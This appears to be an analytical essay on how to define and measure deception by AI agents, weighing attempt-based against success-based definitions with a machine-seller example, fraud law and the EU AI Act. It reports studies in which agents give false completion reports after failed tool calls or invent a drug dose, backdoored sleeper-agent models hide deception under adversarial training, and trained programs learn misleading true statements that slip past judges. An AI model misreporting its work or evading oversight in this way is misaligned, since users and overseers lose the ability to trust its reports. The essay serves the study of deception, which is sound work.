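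The definition compares the agent's report with what happened in the run and doesn't mention an aim to deceive. Guo and colleagues suggest that the false reports arise because training rewards answers that look complete, and because agents treat an error message as a minor setback. They say this can happen without any objective to deceive. Many tasks also required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left little room to mention a broken tool. When they dropped this requirement for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points.

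But many of the false reports aren't simple errors either. In one run the agent searched for the dose of a drug, recorded that it had found none, and then gave a specific dose. It had no information about the dose, so this claim was closer to bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, than to a lie. But it had much better evidence that its answer didn't come from the file. Similarly, a seller who can't open the housing and writes "motor in good condition" has no view about the motor, but knows that nobody inspected it.

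When the researchers told the three models to report problems and not to guess, the deceptive share fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2 and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. The models could often report the failure when told to, so inability is a poor explanation for why they hadn't done so before. But this doesn't show that they had been trying to mislead anyone. They may have had no reason to treat the failure as worth mentioning.

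A language model judged whether each report disclosed the problem. Because no user read the reports, the rates measure how often a report would mislead a reader who trusted it, not how often reports actually misled anyone.

### Was the model trying to deceive anyone?

Most definitions still require us to decide what a model believed and what it was trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

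Attempts are hard to identify because a trained response can look like a strategy. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, and then play in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it goes on whining in the same way, the whining is probably a habit. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

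Another difficulty is that researchers often get a model to lie by giving it a role in a story, for example as a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered this prompt with a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of its posture and facial expression, as a novelist might, and a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying to the reader. The same problem arises to a lesser degree in Among Us, where every agent plays a role in a game. Role-play may make little difference to the target, because a crewmate can act on a false statement whether or not the impostor "meant" it. It matters more if we want to know whether the same model would deceive someone without being assigned the role.

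The target may also be role-playing, which makes its approval and votes weaker evidence of what it believes. If *b* treats the scenario as an exercise, it may approve a proposal because the exercise seems to call for approval. Smith, Guo and colleagues did not control for whether their models recognised the test. Taraz and colleagues found that some of their models often did, although this didn't suppress deception.

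A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and mostly kept saying so when they told it to stop role-playing. When they told it only to *pretend* to be Qwen, it didn't keep claiming to be Qwen in the same way. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief, its answer was false but not a lie. So we can't establish B_a ¬φ just by asking *a* about φ in a different conversation, because *a* may not believe the same thing in both.

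A model's written reasoning helps researchers identify an attempt to deceive when it states that aim outright. But the reasoning isn't always an accurate account of how the model reached its answer, so researchers who label a case as honest whenever the reasoning contains no plan to deceive will miss any deception that the model doesn't write down. The agents that convinced themselves they were being honest pose a similar problem, because their reasoning often ended with that claim.

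### Does the answer depend on what the recipient knows?

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses the example of a machine that tosses two coins to show how little a deceptive-looking transcript proves. One coin decides whether the machine says it will trade shares on inside information, and the other decides whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine says it will trade and keep quiet about it. The two tosses are independent, so the machine isn't trying to hide the trade, but a measure based only on what it says would count these cases as deception.

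Chance also affects a language model's answers. The model gives each possible next word a score, and the program running it often picks a word at random in proportion to those scores, so it can produce a false answer even when the model scored the true one higher. Shkolnikov proposes looking at the scores directly. Suppose the model has made the forbidden trade and scores denying it higher than admitting it. We then check a case where it made no trade. If it scores a false confession higher than the truth there, although confessing would gain it nothing, it may simply be inaccurate. If it scores the false answer higher only when the falsehood protects its profit, the advantage probably contributes to its choice.

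We can test whether the recipient's beliefs matter by changing what the recipient knows. In the sale, we could compare a *b* who knows nothing about the machine with a *b* who has the mechanic's report and has told *a* so. If *a* says that the machine is sound in order to convince *b*, it should have less reason to say so in the second case. If *a* is just as inclined to say it, the claim looks more like a habit. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's test with the sceptical dog owner works the same way.

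Shkolnikov ran guessing games and stock-trading scenarios on two families of open-weight models. Some of the behaviour looked deceptive but did not have the mechanism it seemed to suggest. Other interventions showed that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a misleading answer. This is fairly direct evidence for an aim of the kind that H_a B_b φ describes, as long as the change to the prompt alters only the recipient's knowledge. It is not evidence of success, which Shkolnikov's definition of deceit doesn't require. It also doesn't show where the aim came from, which may have been the prompt or the training data.

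The same paper also gives a reason to be careful with *a*'s later admissions. Suppose we ask a model to choose a secret number and reply only "done", and then ask what the number was. If we allow randomness only in the final reply, every run reaches the last question in the same state, yet the answers can still differ. So the model can't already have chosen a different number in each run. Similarly, when *a* admits after a run that it said something it believed false, it may be rereading its messages and noticing the contradiction for the first time. The 82% of false claims that *a* admitted in Smith, Guo and colleagues' experiments therefore show that *a* could recognise them as false, but not that it did so when it made them.

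### Asking the target

Neither *Inter-Agent Influence* nor *Trilemma* asked *b* how likely it thought φ was before and after *a*'s message, although the measure of belief misalignment that Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues proposed needs this comparison. Researchers can easily make it with language-model agents by copying the conversation just before *a* speaks and again afterward, asking *b* in each copy whether the machine is sound, and then discarding the copies. The original conversation continues without the questions, so they can't affect whether *b* buys.

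Shkolnikov criticises an earlier guessing-game study for questioning copies of a conversation in this way, because the answer shows only what the model favours once it has read the question. This objection is serious if we want to know which secret number the model chose earlier. It matters less for *b*, because we want to know what *b* now believes about the machine, and *b* needn't have settled on an answer in advance. But the question could still make *b* examine a claim that it would otherwise have acted on without thinking, which would make *b* look less deceived than it was.

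Researchers could also use copies to test whether *a*'s claim caused the belief. Starting from the same point, they could let *a*'s false claim reach *b* in some copies and replace it with a harmless remark in others. If *b* comes to believe φ much more often with the claim than without it, the claim affects whether *b* believes φ. Friends, earlier beliefs and persistent argument can't explain the gap because they are the same in both groups. These copies would play roughly the same role as the selected worlds in the definition of deception by lying. They would also provide the random assignment that the comparison between 43% and 27% lacks.

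The table lists what each study recorded. "From the prompt" means the researchers gave the agent an aim or role that calls for deception.

| Study | *a*'s statement | What *a* believed | *a*'s aim | What *b* believed | What *b* did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, Guo and colleagues | Claims that the documents contradict | *a*'s own account after the run | From the prompt | Not measured | Approved or rejected the proposal |
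| Taraz and colleagues | False claims and misdirection | Written reasoning, and what *a* had read | Written reasoning, and a comparison without the motive | Not measured | Took or refused a task |
| Milkowski and Weninger | Falsification, concealment and equivocation | Not measured separately | From the prompt | Not measured | Voted, and won or lost |
| Guo and colleagues | Final report, compared with the run | Logs in selected cases | Not measured | No user took part | No user took part |
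| Shkolnikov | Misleading answers and the scores behind them | What the prompt had told the model | Whether the preference changes with what the recipient knows | Not the object of the test | Not the object of the test |

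## When should a definition require success?

Even researchers who knew what *a* believed, what *a* wanted and what *b* came to believe would have to decide which of these facts matter for calling something deception. An attempt-based definition counts every attempt to deceive, while a success-based definition counts only the attempts that work. An effect-only definition, like some functional definitions, counts any false belief or loss that *a*'s conduct causes, whatever *a*'s aim.

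### One seller and two buyers

Suppose *a* offers 100 defective machines to a credulous buyer and 100 to a sceptical one, and says each time that the machine is sound. The credulous buyer believes 80 of these lies and the sceptical buyer believes 5. Each buyer buys the machine whenever they believe the lie, and loses 20 on it.

| | Credulous buyer | Sceptical buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Lies told | 100 | 100 |
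| Lies believed | 80 | 5 |
| Attempts per machine offered | 100% | 100% |
| Successes per machine offered | 80% | 5% |
| Buyer's losses | 1,600 | 100 |

The success rate differs by a factor of sixteen, although *a* says the same thing with the same aim every time. Counting successes can also rank sellers in the wrong order. Suppose another seller lies to the credulous buyer about only 10 machines in 100, and the buyer believes 8 of the lies. This seller would count as more deceptive than *a* was with the sceptical buyer, by 8 successes to 5.

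A short test makes the problem worse. If the sceptical buyer has a 5% chance of believing each lie, the chance that ten lies all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A tester who counted only successful lies would then usually find no deception, even though the seller lied all ten times.

The attempt rate can also depend on the buyer. *a* lied to both buyers because its policy was fixed, but a cautious deceiver like the one Sarkadi and colleagues programmed lies only when it expects the target to trust it, so it would not try to deceive the sceptical buyer. Testers measuring an agent's honesty therefore have to vary the buyers even if they count only attempts.

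### Honesty, harm and resistance

A definition used to judge honesty should count attempts, since *a* is no more honest when *b* sees through the lie. How dangerous *a* is also depends on *a*'s skill, which success rates help to measure if every seller faces the same buyers. But those rates won't carry over to a market with a different mix of buyers. For example, *a*'s success rate would be 12.5% with nine sceptical buyers for every credulous one, and 42.5% with equal numbers of each.

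The number of attempts to deceive is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a dealer with a faulty testing instrument sincerely tells 100 buyers that their defective machines are sound. All of them believe it, and together they lose 2,000. The dealer has made no attempt to deceive anyone, while *a* made 100 attempts on the sceptical buyer and cost that buyer 100. An attempt-based definition therefore gives the dealer a score of zero, as does a success-based definition that requires an aim, and only the effect-only definition counts the larger loss.

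Failed lies can cause harm too. If the sceptical buyer pays a mechanic 2 to check each machine, the checks cost 200, which is twice what the buyer loses on the five lies that work. A measure of harm should include that cost if the buyer pays it because of sellers like *a*, but a count of false beliefs would leave it out.

To test how well buyers resist deception, we should measure the share of lies that each buyer believes, which is the number that was misleading about *a*. It doesn't matter whether anyone is trying to deceive the buyers, so the testers can read the false claims from a script. But they should include true claims as well. A buyer who believes 5 of 100 false claims and 90 of 100 true ones is good at telling them apart, while one who believes 5 of each distrusts nearly everything and will miss most of the sound machines.

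### Proving that a protocol excludes deception

Sakama and colleagues leave open the problems of detecting dishonest agents and preventing deception from succeeding. A protocol can prevent deception from succeeding without detecting who is dishonest. Suppose *b* is a program that accepts "the machine is sound" only with a report carrying a mechanic's digital signature, which *a* cannot forge. Then *a* can still lie that the machine is sound, but *b* will not believe it.

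A designer could try to prove that the protocol never reaches a state where

¬φ ∧ (LIE_ab(φ) ⇒ B_b φ)

is true, which would exclude successful lies. It would not exclude misleading true statements, or fresh paint. A stronger guarantee excludes every state where

¬φ ∧ E_a B_b φ

is true, so that *a* never brings about *b*'s false belief that the machine is sound, by a lie or in any other way. This formula contains nothing about *a*'s intentions, which is convenient, because the designer controls the messages and can't inspect the minds of everyone who may join.

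Such a proof assumes that *b* follows the rule, so it doesn't cover a buyer who also believes unsigned claims. A protocol under which *b* never believes anything about the machine would also pass, so the designer should separately prove that *b* comes to believe φ when the machine is sound and the mechanic has signed.

Experiments can't replace the proof here. Even if they showed that 95% of lies fail, a seller who lied in each of 1,000 trades with the sceptical buyer would still succeed about 50 times.

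### Penalising deception in training

A company that trains a sales program to avoid deceiving buyers may have to decide whether to penalise every attempt at deception or only those that succeed. One argument for penalising every attempt is that the program otherwise learns from a failed lie only that the lie failed. It may then keep lying, or learn to lie better.

To see when this is right, suppose that a sale earns the program 10 and that a defective machine sells only if the buyer believes the lie. Lying also saves time, which is worth 1 whether or not the buyer is convinced. Being honest earns it 0, and the penalty is 15. The table gives the program's average reward for one lie.

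| What the company penalises | Lying to the credulous buyer | Lying to the sceptical buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 1.5 |
| Successful lies | −3 | 0.75 |
| Every lie | −6 | −13.5 |

If the penalty applies only to successful deception, the program does best by being honest with the credulous buyer and lying to the sceptical one. The sceptical buyer rarely believes the lies, but the program will still have the habit of lying when a sceptical buyer becomes less careful or the program becomes more persuasive.

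The argument assumes that the program can tell the buyers apart and that a failed lie earns something. If the program can't tell them apart and meets both equally often, a lie earns −1.125 on average, so the program does best to stop lying altogether. Without the 1 for saved time, a lie would earn −0.25 with the sceptical buyer and −4 with the credulous one. Successes would then still discourage lying to the sceptical buyer, but only one-sixteenth as strongly as to the credulous buyer.

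One objection to penalising attempts is that someone, or another program, must judge what the sales program was trying to do, and the judge will make mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, and that the judge recognises 90 of them but also flags 5% of the 900 honest statements. Then 45 of the 135 penalties fall on honest statements, and the program may learn to say less about the machines or to speak more vaguely.

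The deception that the judge misses could be a bigger problem. If the judge catches 90% of plain lies but only 10% of palters (true but misleading statements), and both convince the credulous buyer equally well, a plain lie earns 9 − 13.5 = −4.5 on average and a palter earns 9 − 1.5 = 7.5. Training would then produce a program that palters about the March inspection.

The difficulty of judging intention is a serious objection, but it doesn't support penalising successes instead. If "success" means intentional deception that works, the judge still has to identify the intention, and also has to establish what the buyer believed and why. The judge can avoid the question of intention only by penalising every false belief the program causes, whether or not it was intended. That would penalise honest mistakes, which a company might accept in order to make its program check the machines. But it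 would leave failed lies uncorrected, which was the original complaint.

A penalty could instead depend on how each statement would affect the beliefs of a fixed, simulated buyer who trusts the program, like Abdulhai and colleagues' naïve listener. This would remove the need to judge the program's intention, but it would still penalize honest mistakes. It would work on palters, which mislead with true statements, only if the simulated buyer drew the same false conclusions from them as a real buyer.

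Some experiments bear on the worry about fallible judges. Starace and colleagues describe work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to behave deceptively when a particular trigger appeared and then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. The behaviour persisted, and Starace and colleagues report that one method, adversarial training, taught the models to hide it better. We would expect this if training corrects only what the trainers can see. But Hubinger and colleagues trained the deception in deliberately, so the result is weaker evidence about deception that a program learns from being rewarded for sales. Starace and colleagues also report that Schoen and colleagues reduced scheming in models with a method called deliberative alignment but did not eliminate it, so training against deceptive behaviour can have some effect.

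A judge that relies on written reasoning faces a similar risk, since Taraz and colleagues' agents acknowledged fewer of their false claims after being told never to lie.

None of these experiments compares a penalty on attempts with a penalty on successes. A direct test would train copies of the same model under each rule, then measure how often each copy tried to deceive buyers unlike those in its training. It would have to identify attempts without relying on the judge used in training, because a model that had only learned to avoid detection by that judge would otherwise look honest.

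### How English law dropped the success condition

English law has used both kinds of definition for much the same conduct. Section 15 of the *Theft Act 1968* made it a crime to dishonestly obtain another person's property "by any deception", with the intention of permanently depriving them of it. The deception could be deliberate or reckless, but *b* had to form a false belief as a result, and that belief had to be at least one reason *b* handed over the property. If *b* saw through the lie, a prosecutor could still charge *a* with an attempt.

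The success condition caused trouble in payment card cases, because the verdict could depend on whether the shop assistant had thought about the customer's authority to use the card. Someone who pays with a stolen card implies that he has this authority, but the card issuer has promised to pay the shop either way, so the assistant may never wonder whether he does. In two cases the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that courts could infer deception, because an honest merchant would not knowingly take part in a fraud on the issuer. A defence lawyer writing in Mondaq's *The Fraud Act 2006* recalls that he used to respond by cross-examining the victims to show that they had given the matter no thought, so no false claim had "operated" on their minds.

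The *Fraud Act 2006* removed the requirement that the deception succeed. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending by it to gain something or to cause someone a loss or a risk of loss. The Home Office's explanatory notes to the Act, *Fraud Act 2006* (2006), explain that it is "immaterial" whether the merchant who accepts a card is deceived, and that nobody need gain or lose anything. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, also titled *Fraud Act 2006*, describes the offence as "entirely focused on the conduct of the defendant".

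The Act also covers false statements to machines. Under the old law a machine could not be deceived, because it has no mind and so no beliefs. Section 2 applies when someone submits a false representation to a system that responds to communications, with or without human involvement. If *b* is a purchasing program, a court doesn't have to decide whether the program believed *a*.

Section 2 isn't quite an attempt-based definition of deception, though. It requires an intention to gain or to cause a loss, but doesn't mention an intention to make anyone believe anything. It also requires the representation to be untrue or misleading, and the speaker to know that it is or might be. So *a* does not commit this offence by lying about a machine that turns out to be sound, although that could be an attempt to commit it. The Act thus drops B_b φ and keeps something close to ¬φ, whereas the E formulas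 from the study of trade fraud do the reverse.

Success still matters in fraud law. According to the CPS, the consequences of a fraud affect the sentence and any compensation, and a gain or loss is often what proves that the defendant was dishonest. Likewise, if an agent *a*'s false statements keep producing sales, and *a* makes them only when they do, the pattern is evidence of what *a* is trying to do. The Fraud Act 2006 also keeps a success condition where the harm is getting something for nothing. Section 11, on obtaining services dishonestly, requires the person to actually obtain the service. In one of the Home Office's examples, a man climbs over a wall to watch a football match without paying, and deceives nobody directly.

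The LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, objected to the change in *Law Reform* because the proposals defined crime more by the perpetrator's intent than by the effect on the victim. The success condition was not the only reason for reform. The UK government's *Post-legislative Assessment of the Fraud Act 2006* (2022) states that the old deception offences had been too specific, overlapping and outdated, and reports that a 2012 review found the new Act was working well. This is some reassurance that courts can manage without a success condition, but courts judge one defendant at a time, with witnesses and cross-examination, while a training run may require judging millions of statements.

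### "The objective, or the effect"

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) accepts either an aim or an effect. Article 5(1)(a), as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, prohibits AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the final text extended the ban beyond systems intended to modify behaviour, to cases where the change in behaviour was a "mere" effect. English lawmakers had removed a required effect, whereas the EU added one as an alternative to the aim, which makes sense for systems whose aims are hard to establish.

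Under the EU's AI Act, neither an aim nor an effect is enough to ban a practice. The practice must meet all four conditions that the Future of Privacy Forum counts in the European Commission's guidelines. Recital 29 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the banned practices as likely to cause significant harm, for example to people's health or finances. A sales program that had learned to say every machine was in good condition could fall under the ban without intending anything, but only if it distorted what buyers did and was likely to cause them serious financial loss. A program that lied unsuccessfully could fall under the ban because of its objective, again only if significant harm was likely.

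The effect in question is also on behaviour. The weak message to the buyer who was 60% sure had no such effect at the time, because it led to no purchase. Freshfields, a law firm, summarises the Commission's guidelines as covering false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people *and* influencing their behaviour. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, notes in *Prohibited practices* that those guidelines are not binding.

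According to Starace and colleagues, the Act exempts research and development done before a system reaches the market. For that work, they propose a test that requires neither an intent to deceive nor actual deception. They would grade research on deceptive algorithms by the harm its methods could do, much as biosafety levels grade laboratory work by how dangerous the microbes are. This suits decisions about safeguards, which researchers have to make before anyone has deceived or tried to deceive.

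### A definition for each purpose

The table's recommendation for training is to penalise attempts only where there is good evidence of intention, because training a program against a judge it can learn to fool may teach it to hide its lies.

| Purpose | Definition | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Judging an agent's honesty | Attempt-based | What *a* believed and was aiming at, how often *a* had the chance to deceive, and tests with different kinds of target |
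| Measuring harm to targets | Effect-only | What targets believed, did and lost, compared with what would have happened without *a*'s conduct, including the cost of checking |
| Testing how well targets resist | Effect-only, with the same claims for every target | *b*'s belief before and after each claim, for true claims as well as false ones |
| Verifying that a protocol excludes deception | Effect-only, for every possible run | A proof that *a* can never cause *b* to have a false belief about φ, the assumptions about how *b* forms beliefs, and a proof that *b* can still learn the truth |
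| Penalising deception in training | Attempt-based where intention is clear; otherwise the effect on a fixed, trusting listener | A judge of intention with known error rates, or a simulated listener checked against real ones, and a separate test for hidden attempts |
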